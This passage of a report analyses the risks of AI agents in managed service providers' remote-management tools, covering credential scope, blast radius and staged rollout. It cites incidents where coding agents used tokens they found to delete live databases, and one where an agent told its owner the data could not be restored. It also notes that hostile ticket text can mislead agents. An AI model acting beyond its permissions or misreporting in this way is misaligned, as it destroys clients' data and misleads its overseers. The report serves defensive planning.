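None of these tools runs a script or command on an endpoint. An agent with only this server could find the receptionist's computer and open a ticket about it, but it could not restart the spooler, create a user account, or accidentally delete a client.

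The labels describe the type of operation, which is only a rough guide to how much harm it could do. Correcting a warranty date and moving a patching window, the time when a computer installs its updates, both count as "modify". An agent can change the patching windows for a whole list of computers in one call, and a mistake could leave them without updates or interrupt people at work.

The guide doesn't describe an approval step, so any confirmation has to come from the AI application. It reports that both tools for adding notes to a computer's record failed because N-central required a user ID that the agent couldn't supply. If an agent creates a client or a user role by mistake, a person has to remove it in N-central's own interface. In a notice in *N-central MCP Server*, Kelly credits the server to one N-able engineer, who built it on N-central's existing programming interfaces.

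N-able offers two servers for N-sight, both of which run on the technician's own machine. N-able's *N-sight AI Connect* describes a read-only server with 23 tools, covering areas such as patch status, antivirus and backups, and a "Production" server with additional tools. A provider that only wants reports can install the read-only one, through which a model cannot change anything in N-sight, even if the model misunderstands its task or follows hostile instructions in text it reads.

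Kaseya's MCP servers, released on 17 November 2026, cover Autotask (its ticketing system), Datto RMM and IT Glue (where providers keep their documentation). They are in early access and come with 17 "skills", or ready-made procedures for common tasks. The skills for Datto RMM help technicians decide what to work on first, check a computer's health and find missing patches. Kaseya (2026) also presents the servers as a way for AI tools to act across a provider's systems. But neither its announcement nor Fairfield's *Kaseya Expands Agentic IT Platform With MCP Servers, AI Skills* (2026) lists the functions that change data or explains whether approval is required by default.

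Kaseya's example of a customer using the servers is fairly modest. Inspired IT, an Australian provider, runs a job every Monday that pulls data from Autotask and Datto RMM, prepares a one-page briefing for each department and enters the previous week's staff utilisation in the company's scorecard. The job runs unattended, but by Kaseya's description it writes only to the provider's own business records. Matt Rose, whose Florida company is a Kaseya partner, mainly wanted help with searching. He told Fairfield that the time he spends trying to find things in Autotask is "ridiculous".

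As described, NinjaOne's server goes further than the N-central guide. NinjaOne (2026) announced in October that outside agents could take action directly in its platform, under the same role-based permissions that apply to staff. NinjaOne requires a technician to approve everything its built-in agent, Katana, does, but the announcement does not extend that rule to outside agents. A provider could therefore have an outside agent acting without approval in the same console where Katana needs it.

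A list of community projects on GitHub includes an MCP server for IT Glue that handles passwords and one for NinjaOne that handles scripts. A provider with a suitable API token can use a community server instead of waiting for an official one, so the limits of a vendor's own server don't fully determine what agents can do in its product.

The two kinds of agent also differ in who can test them. A vendor that builds its own agent controls the model, the functions and the approval screen, and can test them together. When a technician connects an outside model, the provider may be using a combination that nobody has tried. The model may be able to read tickets in one vendor's product, passwords in a second and computers in a third. That access makes the Monday briefing possible, but it also means no single vendor sees the whole job.

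The table places each product on the scale by its documented functions. An entry such as "not stated" means that the vendor's documentation does not mention a control, but the product may well have one.

| Product | What it reads | What it can change | Approval by default | Grade | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConnectWise zofiQ | Tickets, past fixes, documentation | Tickets; endpoints through RMM tools, according to its website | Once for each kind of work | Acts alone on approved kinds of ticket | In use; extension to ConnectWise's RMM product planned in January |
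| NinjaOne Katana AI | Device data, alerts, tickets | Tickets on request; scripts and fixes only with approval | Yes, for every action | Proposes; sometimes acts after approval | Early access |
| Atera AI Copilot | Devices, tickets, alerts | Devices, scripts, tickets, some settings | Yes, for actions on devices | Acts after approval | In use |
| Atera Robin | Employees' requests, device health, help articles | Passwords, groups, approved software and scripts | No technician approval; the employee usually enters a code | Acts alone within a set list | In use |
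| N-able's N-central server | Clients, devices, users, tasks | Records, roles, patching windows | None described | Depends on the AI application | Available |
| Kaseya's MCP servers | Tickets, devices, documentation | Not listed | Not stated | At least reads and summarises | Early access; Agent Center planned for 2027 |
| NinjaOne's MCP server | NinjaOne data | Whatever the assigned role permits through the server | Not stated for outside agents | Depends on the AI application | Announced October 2026 |

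A product's grade can change after a provider buys it. Addigy, which sells management software for Apple devices, added AI script writing and an MCP connection in September 2026. Its founder, Jason Dettbarn, expects customers to begin with a human in the loop and then "sort of crank up what they do", according to Fairfield's *Addigy Launches AI-Powered Suite To Automate Apple Device Management For MSPs* (2026). Two providers using the same software could therefore face quite different risks.

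### How an agent differs from a script

Providers automated this work long before they had language models. They use scripts, which are lists of commands written in advance. An RMM tool can run a script on a schedule or when an alert arrives. Datto RMM offers hundreds of ready-made components for this work.

An AI agent chooses its actions at run time, after reading text that no programmer saw in advance, which makes it useful for the many support requests that don't fit a script. For example, a provider might have a script that restarts the print spooler whenever it stops. The script runs the same commands each time, so it can't detect a disconnected cable. If a receptionist emails to say that the printer's lights are off, an agent can read her message and ask her to check the plug.

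An agent is harder to check than a script. A technician can read a whole script and try it on one computer before running it on others, but nobody can list everything an agent might do with next month's tickets. An agent may handle ten printer complaints correctly and the eleventh badly because the employee worded it differently. A script normally treats a ticket's text as data, if it uses the text at all, whereas an agent may treat part of it as an instruction.

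Lee Silverstone, zofiQ's co-founder, told CRN that providers used to automate by building workflows and can now do it by "letting AI learn from your data". This saves a small provider a lot of tedious work, but the data will include technicians' bad habits. If they have often fixed a troublesome program by switching off a security setting, an agent that learns from their tickets could do the same. zofiQ's approval stage gives the provider a chance to notice this if someone examines the proposed process closely.

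Scripts can also do great damage. A faulty script repeats the same mistake on every computer it reaches, and the Kaseya attackers sent ransomware through VSA without AI. An agent adds uncertainty about which action will run.

Robin's list of approved scripts is a sensible compromise. The agent chooses among them at run time, but a person has already read each one. It can still choose the wrong script or run one at the wrong time, but it cannot create new commands this way. Copilot can write a new script for the problem at hand, which is more flexible but depends much more on the technician who reads the script before confirming.

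### The case for using agents

Vendors argue that providers have more work than staff. Rivelo told CRN that ticket volumes keep rising while good people are hard to find and harder to keep. He was selling a remedy, but the industry's structure supports his claim. Most British providers are very small and their clients pay modest fees, so a provider that must hire someone for every few new clients has little money to do so.

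Round-the-clock cover may be the strongest argument for using AI agents. Clients' employees get locked out of their accounts in the evening and at weekends, when few small providers have staff on duty, and Robin can reset their passwords at those hours. Attackers also work at those hours, so an agent that watched alerts overnight and woke a technician for the serious ones would be valuable even if it could not make changes itself.

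In its October announcement, NinjaOne wrote that IT teams could fix software flaws within minutes, compared with an industry norm of 43 days, a figure it credits to Verizon. The claim is about its vulnerability and automatic patching products, not Katana. It also compares the speed of a tool with the time organisations take in practice. Some of those 43 days will be spent testing, waiting for a quiet evening or putting the work off, so faster software can shorten only part of the delay.

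Faster patching is still needed, since many N-central servers lacked their fixes during the summer's attacks. Ordinary automation can already install most updates on endpoints, so an agent would probably help most with computers where an update failed and somebody has to work out why.

In Kaseya's 2026 survey, 53% of providers said they use AI to automate workflows in ticketing, patching and monitoring, although more than half have automated only about a quarter of their workflows. Only 13% earn meaningful revenue from AI and automation services. The 53% figure covers AI automation in general, so it does not show how many providers let an agent act.

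IT companies have reservations too. Participants at a Sydney roundtable in November named productivity as the best current business case for AI agents, according to Mallis (2026), in *Photos*. But some complained of "AI washing", and the group wanted people to stay involved. Mallis reported these doubts even though ConnectWise, which sells such agents, sponsored the event.

### What the vendors' figures measure

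The published performance figures come almost entirely from the companies that sell the agents and from customers they chose to quote.

| Vendor | Claimed result | Where the claim comes from |
|---|---|---|
| ConnectWise | 90–97% accuracy in sorting tickets; 5–10 minutes saved per ticket | Its January announcement |
| ConnectWise | 86% fewer escalations | One named customer, Fusion Computing, in April |
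| ConnectWise | 30–40% fewer tickets for early adopters | Rivelo, in a June interview |
| Atera | 11–13 hours a week saved per technician with Copilot; up to 40% of IT work handled by IT Autopilot | Its claims at the May 2025 launch |
| Atera | 80% fewer simple tickets with Robin | Its product documentation |
| N-able | IT work up to 70% faster with N-zo | Its claim at the April launch |

SiliconANGLE's *Atera debuts IT Autopilot to offload Tier 1 tasks from technicians* (2025) reported Atera's launch figures, and Security Point Break's *N-able Links ChatGPT, Copilot to Live IT Data* reported N-able's. The N-able article added that results would depend on how much access customers were willing to grant and how tightly they controlled the actions. A provider that limits an agent's access to prevent damage may also save less time.

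In April, a service desk team lead at Fusion Computing reported the 86% reduction in escalations. By June, Rivelo was telling Fairfield that "some partners" were seeing a reduction of about that size. Other customers may have matched it, but ConnectWise has not named them in either place. The measure is also ambiguous, because escalations fall both when an agent solves problems that would otherwise have gone to a senior technician and when it closes tickets it should have passed on.

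Accuracy in sorting tickets is a more useful measure, although an overall percentage doesn't show how serious each mistake is. At 90–97% accuracy, between 30 and 100 of every 1,000 tickets a provider receives each month would be missorted. Staff can usually correct those in a minute or two. The same error rate would be alarming for commands that run as Local System, and there is no reason to assume that an agent runs commands as accurately as it sorts tickets.

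None of these vendors cites an independent test to support its claims. A good test would give several agents the same faults on computers belonging to several fictional clients, with the right fix known in advance. It would run each case more than once, since an agent may choose differently the second time, and record every time an agent touched the wrong client's computer. It would also count harmful actions separately from failures to fix a problem. An agent that solved 95 of 100 problems would be helpful if it left the other five alone, but might not be worth having if it ran the wrong command on them.

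## How far one bad action spreads

A wrong command sent through a provider's console could stop 200 businesses from working, while the same command on one laptop might take a technician an hour to fix. Security engineers use the term blast radius for the number of clients and endpoints that one compromised credential or wrong action can harm. Blast radius depends mainly on how many clients the credential reaches, how quickly the action spreads between them and how soon someone stops it. AI agents have already destroyed companies' data with no attacker involved. None of the well-documented cases happened at a managed service provider, but several involved the kind of broad permissions that providers' tools have.

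### A simple model

A rough estimate of the blast radius needs only three numbers:

> Clients harmed = the smaller of (clients the credential reaches) and (clients acted on per minute × minutes until someone stops it)

This illustration shows which of the three numbers matters most in a given situation. It would be a poor way to predict a real incident because it assumes that the action spreads at a steady pace, harms every client it reaches and does no further damage once someone stops it.

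SCKit, the toolkit that spread through hijacked ScreenConnect consoles in November 2026, reached 48 organisations in about 90 minutes, an average of roughly one every two minutes. The pace was uneven, with a third of the computers reached in the first ten minutes. If the organisations followed the same pattern, about 16 had been hit by then, three times as many as at a steady pace. A provider that reacted within ten minutes would therefore have saved fewer clients than the average rate suggests.

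The SCKit rate also combines several providers' consoles, so it does not measure how fast an attack spreads from one stolen login. Public accounts do not explain why the count ended at 48. If it ended because the attackers had run out of computers they could reach, a response at minute 91 would not have protected anyone.

### An invented provider

Suppose a provider has 200 clients with 25 endpoints each, about four times as many clients as a mid-sized provider in the trade surveys. If a bad action spreads at SCKit's average pace of one client every two minutes and someone stops it after 90 minutes, it harms 45 clients. Each row of the table below changes one number and keeps the other two the same.

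| What changes | Clients harmed | Endpoints harmed, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: 200 clients in reach, one every two minutes, stopped after 90 minutes | 45 | 1,125 |
| The credential reaches 100 clients | 45 | 1,125 |
| The credential reaches 20 clients | 20 | 500 |
| The action takes ten minutes per client | 9 | 225 |
| The action reaches 20 clients a minute | 200 | 5,000 |
| Someone stops it after 10 minutes | 5 | 125 |
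| Someone stops it after 8 hours | 200 | 5,000 |

The action reaches only 45 clients in the time available, so halving the credential's reach from 200 clients to 100 makes no difference here, while cutting it to 20 does help. A provider that takes 50 clients off an agent's token may feel safer, but an action this slow would still affect just as many clients.

An action can also spread faster, because an RMM console can send one command to every endpoint at once. At 20 clients a minute, it covers all 200 in ten minutes. Stopping it after 15 minutes is then no better than stopping it after 90, and reach is the only one of the three numbers that still matters much. Even at the slower pace, the action reaches every client in less than seven hours, so if it starts when the last technician goes home at 6 p.m., it finishes before 1 a.m.

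The endpoint figures are upper limits, since an action may touch only some of a client's computers. SCKit reached an average of six computers per organisation, but that can be enough to close a small firm if one of them is the server that holds its files.

### One fault repeated 200 times

The model counts the clients an action reaches, but an action that reaches 200 clients may not harm all of them. The number harmed depends on how many share the same fault.

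Suppose the provider makes the same change for all 200 clients, and the change has a 1% chance of harming each one. If the chances are independent, as when each client has its own unusual software that might clash with the change, the provider should expect to harm about two clients. If the harm depends on one common fault, such as a mistake in the change itself, the average is still two, but there is a 1% chance that all 200 clients are harmed and a 99% chance that none are.

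| | Independent faults | One common fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of clients harmed | 2 | 2 |
| Chance that no client is harmed | 13% | 99% |
| Chance that 10 or more are harmed | About 1 in 25,000 | 1% |
| Chance that all 200 are harmed | Effectively zero | 1% |

A provider can cope if two clients' systems break on most days, because its technicians can fix them by the evening, but it may not survive 200 breaking at once. A fault that affects every client is easy to miss until it happens, because nearly all changes work. If 1 change in 100 causes such a fault and the provider makes one change a week, the chance of at least one such fault within a year is about 41%.

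An AI agent's mistakes can be of either kind. They are closer to independent when they come from something specific to one client, such as a badly worded email or a wrong entry in that client's documentation. A model's output is also partly random, so an agent that gets a problem wrong at one client may get the same problem right at the next.

However, a provider will normally use one model with one set of instructions for all its clients. If those instructions leave out a necessary check, every session leaves it out. Random variation between sessions helps little when the model's most common choice is the wrong one. Agents from different vendors may also run on the same model, so adding a second agent does not guarantee an independent judgment.

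Fixes that an agent has learned from old tickets are a particular worry, because a fix that worked at ten clients will look reliable. If it works by turning off a security setting, every client that receives it is exposed to the same attack, even though the tickets were closed successfully. Many clients can also have the same problem at once. When a Windows update breaks printing, dozens of clients report it on the same morning, and an agent with a bad fix could apply it at each one.

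If a vendor replaces the model behind its agent overnight, any new harmful behavior appears at every provider that uses the agent on the same day. Vendors publish average accuracy figures, which can be the same for an agent that harms two clients a week and one that harms none for two years and then harms all of them.

### CrowdStrike, July 2024

In the best-known example of a fault shared by many machines, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world on 19 July 2024. No attacker or AI agent was involved. *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1%* (Doan and Day, 2024) reports Microsoft's estimate that the update affected 8.5 million devices, under 1% of all Windows machines.

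CrowdStrike's Falcon product installs a program called a sensor on each endpoint. Like an RMM tool's endpoint program, the sensor has very deep rights on the computer and takes updates from its vendor without approval from anyone at the machine. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes the update as a routine one meant to collect data on possible new attack techniques. According to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*, the company relied on tests it had done in March, and the new content caused a memory error that Windows could not handle. CrowdStrike released the update at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later, at 05:27.

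CrowdStrike's mistake affected about 109,000 computers a minute. At that rate, stopping a few minutes sooner or later changes the total by more computers than most providers will ever manage. CrowdStrike noticed and reversed the mistake in 78 minutes, which was faster than many small firms could have managed but still not fast enough. The timing limited the damage somewhat, because it was just after midnight in New York and computers that were switched off throughout those 78 minutes escaped.

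Withdrawing the update did not repair the computers that had already crashed. CrowdStrike's *Statement on Falcon Content Update for Windows Hosts* gave a manual workaround for machines that kept crashing before they could download the correction. It took until 29 July for about 99% of Windows sensors to be back online, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024). The number of sensors online normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so recovery was more or less complete after ten days.

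That kind of repair would take the invented provider 1,250 hours if each of its 5,000 endpoints needed 15 minutes of a technician's time. A team of 25 technicians would need more than a week, with nobody left to answer other calls. The same team could repair two clients' endpoints in half an hour.

The Stack reported that CrowdStrike had used an automated validator to approve updates of this type, without testing how they behaved on real endpoints. CrowdStrike promised to test updates better, deploy them more carefully and give customers more control over when they arrive. Since the fault crashed computers almost at once, even a short trial on a small group of them would very probably have caught it.

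### Agents that destroyed data

AI agents have also caused smaller accidents. In the most cited early case, in July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, a software entrepreneur, during a code freeze (a period when nobody is supposed to change anything), according to danilchenko's *AI Agent Guardrails That Work*. The agent told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he tried anyway and succeeded.

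The 2026 case with the fullest public record is PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental firms. In April its coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test environment when it hit a credential problem. It found an API token stored on the user's machine and used it to delete a storage volume, which turned out to hold the live database. The deletion took nine seconds. The outage that followed lasted more than 30 hours, according to Farrant (2026), *AI coding assistant wipes company's entire database and then writes an apology*.

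Railway, the company that hosted the database, gave its own version of events in Abdelwahab's post *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The token covered everything in the customer's account, although Railway also offers tokens for a single project. People who deleted a volume through Railway's web dashboard had 48 hours to change their minds, but there was no such delay when a program deleted one through the API. Railway has since added the delay to the API, and it acknowledges that its set-up process made the broadest token the easiest to create.

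Accounts differ on how much data PocketOS recovered. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports the founder's complaint that the backups were on the same volume as the live data, so one call deleted both. A month later, Halamish and Tokarev (2026) wrote in *Agent-Inflicted Damage* that PocketOS had fallen back on a three-month-old copy and permanently lost some data. That was true for the first two days at most. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* includes the founder's message of 27 April that Railway had recovered the data, apparently all of it. Abdelwahab explains that Railway keeps separate off-site copies in case of disaster.

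Customers could not have counted on this rescue. Twelve days before the founder's first post, another Railway customer who had deleted a volume through the API asked for help in a forum thread, *Postgress volume lost*. An employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent. In a later thread, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer had erased data in a database without deleting the volume that held it, and Railway answered that this was a very different situation. An undo feature covers the kinds of deletion its designers planned for, and an agent can delete data in other ways.

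The table lists these cases and four others. The evidence is uneven, and for the September and October cases it is mostly press reports of what the owners said.

| Case | Permission the agent held | What it did | Time | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Write access to a live database | Deleted it during a code freeze | No published figure | Owner restored it |
| DataTalks.Club, early 2026 | Control of the site's cloud servers and backups | Deleted both during a server migration | No published figure | Owner recovered the data later |
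| PocketOS, April 2026 | Account-wide token | Deleted the live database's volume | 9 seconds | Host restored it from off-site copies after an outage of over 30 hours |
| A developer's project files, September 2026 | The developer's own file access | Deleted about 48,000 files | 103 seconds | Not reported |
| A Swedish television series, October 2026 | Access to the production server | Deleted the finished season | No published figure | Backups reportedly failed; broadcaster postponed the premiere |
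| A law professor's notes, November 2026 | Access to his working files | Deleted a syllabus and a year of lecture notes | No published figure | Recovered from Dropbox's version history |

OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026) attributes the DataTalks.Club loss to overreliance on the agent and too few safeguards, such as a manual review or a tested backup. The September case happened even though the developer had told the agent to change only a test copy. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) reports that a Windows feature that makes one folder point to another led the agent to misjudge where the test copy ended. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* presents the figures in its title as the developer's allegation. If they are right, the agent deleted more than 460 files a second, too fast for anyone watching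 the screen to save most of them.

The television case is the worst of the six if the reports are accurate. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes the agent as unsupervised, and TechRadar's *AI agent reportedly wipes entire season of Swedish TV show before premiere* puts the loss at "hundreds of days" of production work. In a separate case, William Baude, a University of Chicago professor who had only asked an agent to renumber some pages, got his files back because the agent could not reach the older versions stored in Dropbox.

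A few larger organisations have had similar trouble. Halamish and Tokarev describe a 13-hour outage of a cost-analysis system at Amazon Web Services, after an agent decided to "delete and recreate" part of a live environment while troubleshooting. Their account is second-hand. Amazon blamed misconfigured access controls rather than the AI, but both explanations may be right, since better controls would have blocked the agent's request.

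It is hard to say how common such accidents are. Halamish and Tokarev, who work for the data security company Cyera, examined 7,246 public reports dated September 2023 to May 2026 and found 188 in which an agent harmed an organisation with no attacker involved. They classed 65 incidents as deletions. An AI model did the first sorting, which people then reviewed. The published categories add up to 218, which matches neither the 188 nor the 344 cases in their wider total. The count rose steeply from December 2025, but use of coding agents rose too, so the increase doesn't show whether each agent became more dangerous.

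Surveys give much higher figures. Infosecurity Magazine's *Unchecked AI Agents Cause Cybersecurity Incidents at Two Thirds of Firms* reports research by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, and the vendor Token Security. Incidents in this research include data exposure and financial loss, so the figure doesn't show how often agents delete things.

None of these incidents involved an agent harming an MSP's clients, and there is no well-known public case of that happening. PocketOS is the closest in structure, because many rental firms depended on its database and lost their bookings at the same time. The lack of cases is only mildly reassuring, because agents that can act on clients' endpoints are new, and a provider that repaired an agent's mistake overnight would have little reason to announce it. The trade publication Business of Tech has forecast that, if current trends continue,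 there will be a widely publicised agent incident affecting several clients by the end of 2027.

### Ways to limit the spread

Providers can reduce each number in the model and make the harm easier to undo. These measures protect against different things, so a provider that relies on only one will still have gaps.

Staged rollout means applying a change to a small group first and to the rest only after checking the result. The hypothetical provider might start with two clients, add 20 more the next day and finish with the other 178. Suppose the change has a fault that harms every client that receives it, and the check after each of the first two stages has a 90% chance of catching it. The fault then harms an average of about six clients, compared with 200 if the change goes to everyone at once. It still has a 1% chance of getting past both checks and harming all 200.

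Trying a change on two clients before the other 198 works well against faults that clients share, but does almost nothing about faults that arise independently at each client. If each client has its own 1% chance of trouble, the first two will both be fine 98% of the time, and that result can't be used to predict what will happen at the other 198. The choice of early clients also matters, because two dental practices will not reveal a fault that affects only accounting software. A provider can include its own office computers in the first group so that it bears some of the risk.

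Agents complicate staged rollouts because they often work through tickets one at a time. An agent that applies the same new fix to 40 clients in 40 separate tickets has carried out an unplanned rollout, even though each ticket looks like a small job. The provider needs a control that counts how often the agent has used a fix across all clients and, after the first few uses, blocks it until a person has looked at the results.

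A rate limit slows the spread of a bad action. If the console lets an agent's token change settings at no more than four clients an hour, a bad action harms six clients instead of 45 in 90 minutes, and 32 instead of 200 in an eight-hour night. The console or another program outside the agent has to enforce the limit, because the agent may not follow an instruction to go slowly. The limit should also count endpoints, not requests, because a single request can cover many computers. Rate limits slow legitimate work too. At four clients an hour, a change for all 200 takes 50 hours.

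A provider can set a low limit for risky actions without limiting harmless ones, such as reading disk space at every client within a minute. Blackpoint Cyber's researchers gave similar advice after SCKit. They told Greig that a patch would not remove the danger from a technician's hijacked session and that organisations should put extra safeguards around high-impact administrative actions.

A provider can reduce reach by starting a new session for each ticket, with a credential that works only for the client who sent it. If the agent confuses two clients, or if hostile text in a ticket misleads it, the console blocks any request that concerns another client. In the model, reach falls from 200 clients to one. However, the program that opens the sessions can still reach every client, and an attacker who takes it over can open as many sessions as they like. Separate sessions also don't protect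 against a shared fault, because 200 sessions that use the same AI model and the same bad fix will make the same mistake 200 times, each within its own permissions.

Backups shorten the harm but don't reduce the number of clients hit. They help only if the credential that can destroy the data cannot also destroy the copies. The Swedish producers reportedly lost their season because the backups failed, while Baude's notes survived in a system that his agent could not touch. For a provider, separating the backups means keeping them under a different account, with a login that neither the agent nor the RMM console can use. That takes some effort, because many providers run their clients' backups from the same tools, and technicians like having one login for everything.

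Business of Tech also notes that a backup nobody can delete may still be out of date. An accounting office that restored a perfect copy from three months ago would lose a quarter's work. Restoring also takes time, and a provider that can restore four clients a day would need 50 days for all 200. Backups are therefore much more useful when something else has already limited the number of clients affected.

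### When a patch cannot wait

Staging and rate limits slow down good changes as well as bad ones, which matters most when attackers are already using a flaw. If the invented provider has an urgent patch with a 1% chance of containing a fault that harms every client who gets it, patching all 200 clients immediately harms two on average. Patching two clients first and catching any fault there reduces that average to 0.02, but leaves the other 198 exposed to attackers during the trial. The two choices harm the same number of clients on average if attackers have a 1% chance of harming each waiting client during the trial.

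A day's trial is usually worth having for a routine monthly update, because the delay adds much less risk than the trial removes. When attackers start using a flaw within hours of its publication, as they did with N-central in November 2026, a day may be far too long. A half-hour trial would catch an update that crashes computers immediately, as CrowdStrike's did, but would miss a fault that appears only during the end-of-month payroll run.

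A provider has even less choice when the flaw is in the console itself. If it runs one N-central server, it cannot patch some clients before others. It has to install the fix, switch the server off or accept the risk. The fix may also have drawbacks. N-able's emergency release that month, for example, temporarily removed remote control.

Urgent patching was also the official explanation for several large outages that month. *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the US Director of National Intelligence, ruled out cyberattacks and said that companies were patching flaws "on much larger scale" than before. AI models had found thousands of vulnerabilities in the preceding months, which left administrators less time to prepare each fix. However, Microsoft traced a nearly day-long failure of its Exchange Online email service to two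 bugs, one of them three months old. The Federal Aviation Administration's outage, which led to more than 12,000 flight cancellations, came from a router problem. Hurried patching may have contributed to some of the outages, but the published facts do not establish that it caused them.

A provider can decide before an emergency who may shorten a trial or raise a rate limit, and for how long. Two named technicians could approve the exception by phone, with the normal limits returning automatically after a few hours. The agent should not be able to grant exceptions, because a mistaken agent, or an attacker who controls it, could label any change urgent and send it to all 200 clients.

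## What an agent's credentials allow

An AI agent can do whatever its credential permits in a provider's systems, even if it has been instructed to do less. The best-documented connections to RMM tools give outside software a copy of a technician's rights or request an administrator's. Vendors let providers limit those rights by client and separate read access from write access, but few describe a credential that covers one task for a few minutes. Researchers who studied agents and MCP servers in 2025 and 2026 found that excess rights were common and that many models chose a powerful tool when a weaker one would have worked.

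### Five dimensions of scope

A credential's scope is the set of clients, data and actions that it permits. The potential harm depends on that scope, on how long the credential lasts and on whose behalf the agent uses it. At a hypothetical provider with 200 clients, an agent that writes a monthly report on missing updates only needs to read one kind of data at every client. An agent that resets a password for a dental practice needs a powerful permission, but only at that client and for about a minute.

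An agent's permissions should depend on whose request it is handling. If a client's receptionist asks for access to the payroll folder, the agent may well be able to grant it because the provider's technicians can, even if she should not see the folder. When acting for her, the agent should be able to do only what the provider is allowed to do and she is allowed to request. Otherwise, an outsider who writes a convincing ticket could use the provider's rights.

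The scope of an agent's access also matters within a single request. The survey *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) applies least privilege to which tools an agent can see, whether the current step needs the chosen tool, what details the agent fills in, how much output goes back to the model, and what a helper agent receives. For a provider, the details the agent fills in may matter most, because the same restart function can fix the receptionist's computer or interrupt another client's server, depending on which computer name the agent enters.

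### Tokens that inherit a technician's rights

N-able's hosted server, N-able MCP, covers both of the company's RMM products. Unlike the N-central server with 84 tools, it can run scripts on clients' computers. To connect an AI application, a technician creates an API token in their own N-able account and copies it into the application's settings. The token has the same permissions as that account. In N-able's example, a user has access to 3 of a provider's 10 clients. If an agent with that user's token requests all devices, it receives only those of the three clients.

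Giving an agent the permissions of a technician's account saves work, because the provider has already decided what each technician may do and the agent cannot exceed it. But technicians hold rights for everything they might have to do in a year. At a provider with 25 staff, the person who sets up an AI connection will often be a senior technician or the owner, whose account probably reaches every client. It would be safer to create a separate user with few rights and make the agent's token from that account. If a query returns fewer devices than expected, N-able suggests making a new token from an account with the appropriate access, which could lead a hurried technician to use an account with more rights than the agent needs.

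A token with narrow permissions can also cause mistakes that go unnoticed. When the account lacks permission to read a field, N-able's server may return an empty value instead of an error, and device lists leave out clients that the account cannot reach. An agent asked to check whether every client's laptops are encrypted could therefore check only three of ten clients and present the result as covering all ten. Readers of the report need to know which clients the token covers.

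N-able MCP has three connections. One is read-only, and N-able recommends starting with it for most uses. The production connection can also run scripts and modify devices, and N-able advises treating it with the same care as direct access to the platform. The preview connection can do the same things, but its tools may change without notice. In one place, the guide says its examples use preview "for safety", even though preview has full write access.

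The guide describes one kind of token for all three connections, so the read-only limit seems to come from the connection rather than the token. Changing one address in a settings file may therefore be enough to turn an agent that reads reports into one that runs scripts.

### An administrator account for two features

Some integrations require far more than a technician's rights. The security vendor WatchGuard's instructions for connecting N-central to its product CloudDR require the provider to create an API-only account, which is used by a program rather than a person, give it N-central's Default Administrator role, and turn off its multi-factor authentication. The integration's two listed features are identity rules and an inventory of users.

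Switching off the second factor makes practical sense because a program cannot read a code from someone's phone. But anyone who copies the token can then use it, as with the shared key for the RMM+ add-on. The administrator role is harder to justify. WatchGuard doesn't explain why listing users requires it, and a role that can only read users seems sufficient, at least for the inventory. N-central's programming interface may be part of the problem if it offers no narrower role that works.

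An AI agent can use the same kind of token as CloudDR, which is not itself an agent. The public directory Glama lists an MCP server for N-able's N-central that signs in with this kind of token. The server has read-only, write and full modes, and starts in write mode by default. Its tools can create user roles and access groups and assign users to them. An agent with an administrator's token might therefore be able to give accounts more access, including its own, unless N-central refused the request.

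Providers were giving accounts more permissions than they needed long before AI agents. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites one vendor's analysis, which found that cloud accounts used only 1% of their permissions, and a study that found excess privileges in 99.8% of 447,000 automated workflows on the code-hosting site GitHub. Unused permissions usually cause no trouble, so people have little reason to remove them, but an agent may be the first user of an account to try them.

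### Limits in the tools instead of the credential

A vendor can also narrow an agent's access by giving it fewer tools. N-able has two servers for N-sight. One has 23 read-only tools, and the production server adds 13 that make changes, such as approving patches, running scheduled tasks and removing files from antivirus quarantine.

N-able deliberately left out a tool that lists all devices, so an agent has to request them one site at a time. Three of the heavier listing tools also reject repeated calls within 30 seconds, to stop an agent from looping on a large account. But N-able's *MCP Server (Preview)*, an earlier guide to the hosted server, describes a tool that retrieves every device under management.

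The missing tool slows an agent down but doesn't confine it to one client, because the N-sight server can still list every site and the agent could go through them in turn. The server's read-only limit applies to its tools, not to the API key behind them. If an agent can run other programs on the technician's machine and finds the key there, it can bypass the server, much as PocketOS's coding agent used a token it had found.

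### What clients approve under GDAP

For similar reasons, Microsoft changed how providers get access to clients' cloud accounts. Under the older scheme, delegated admin privileges (DAP), a provider automatically received the Global Administrator role for each new customer, with no expiry date, according to CloudCockpit's *What is GDAP and what does it mean for you*. Microsoft considers DAP open to attack because the access was so powerful and lasted so long.

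Granular delegated admin privileges (GDAP), which the client approves for a fixed period, replaced the older delegated admin privileges (DAP). Microsoft's *Introduction to granular delegated admin privileges (GDAP)* explains that a provider can divide its staff's access by client, so a technician who looks after ten of 200 clients need not have rights at the other 190. Each agreement can last at most two years, according to US Cloud's *Microsoft Granular Delegated Admin Privileges (GDAP)*.

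The scheme already applies to Security Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant for security work. Microsoft recommends that providers using the assistant request the Security operator or Security reader role. The client must then match that role to one inside Security Copilot. The recommendation is a good default, because a reader role is enough for an assistant that summarises alerts.

GDAP is still weaker in practice than its design suggests. A dental practice that hired a provider because none of its staff understand administrator roles will probably approve whatever the provider requests. Two years is also a long time for an agent to hold rights it uses for minutes. GDAP governs the provider's own staff accounts, so it would not have limited the ConnectWise backup application that attackers misused in October 2026. That application had a separate permission in each client's tenant.

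The table compares the documented settings. "Not stated" means that the published material does not describe a limit, and the product may have one.

| Credential | Clients | Data and actions | Duration | On whose behalf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
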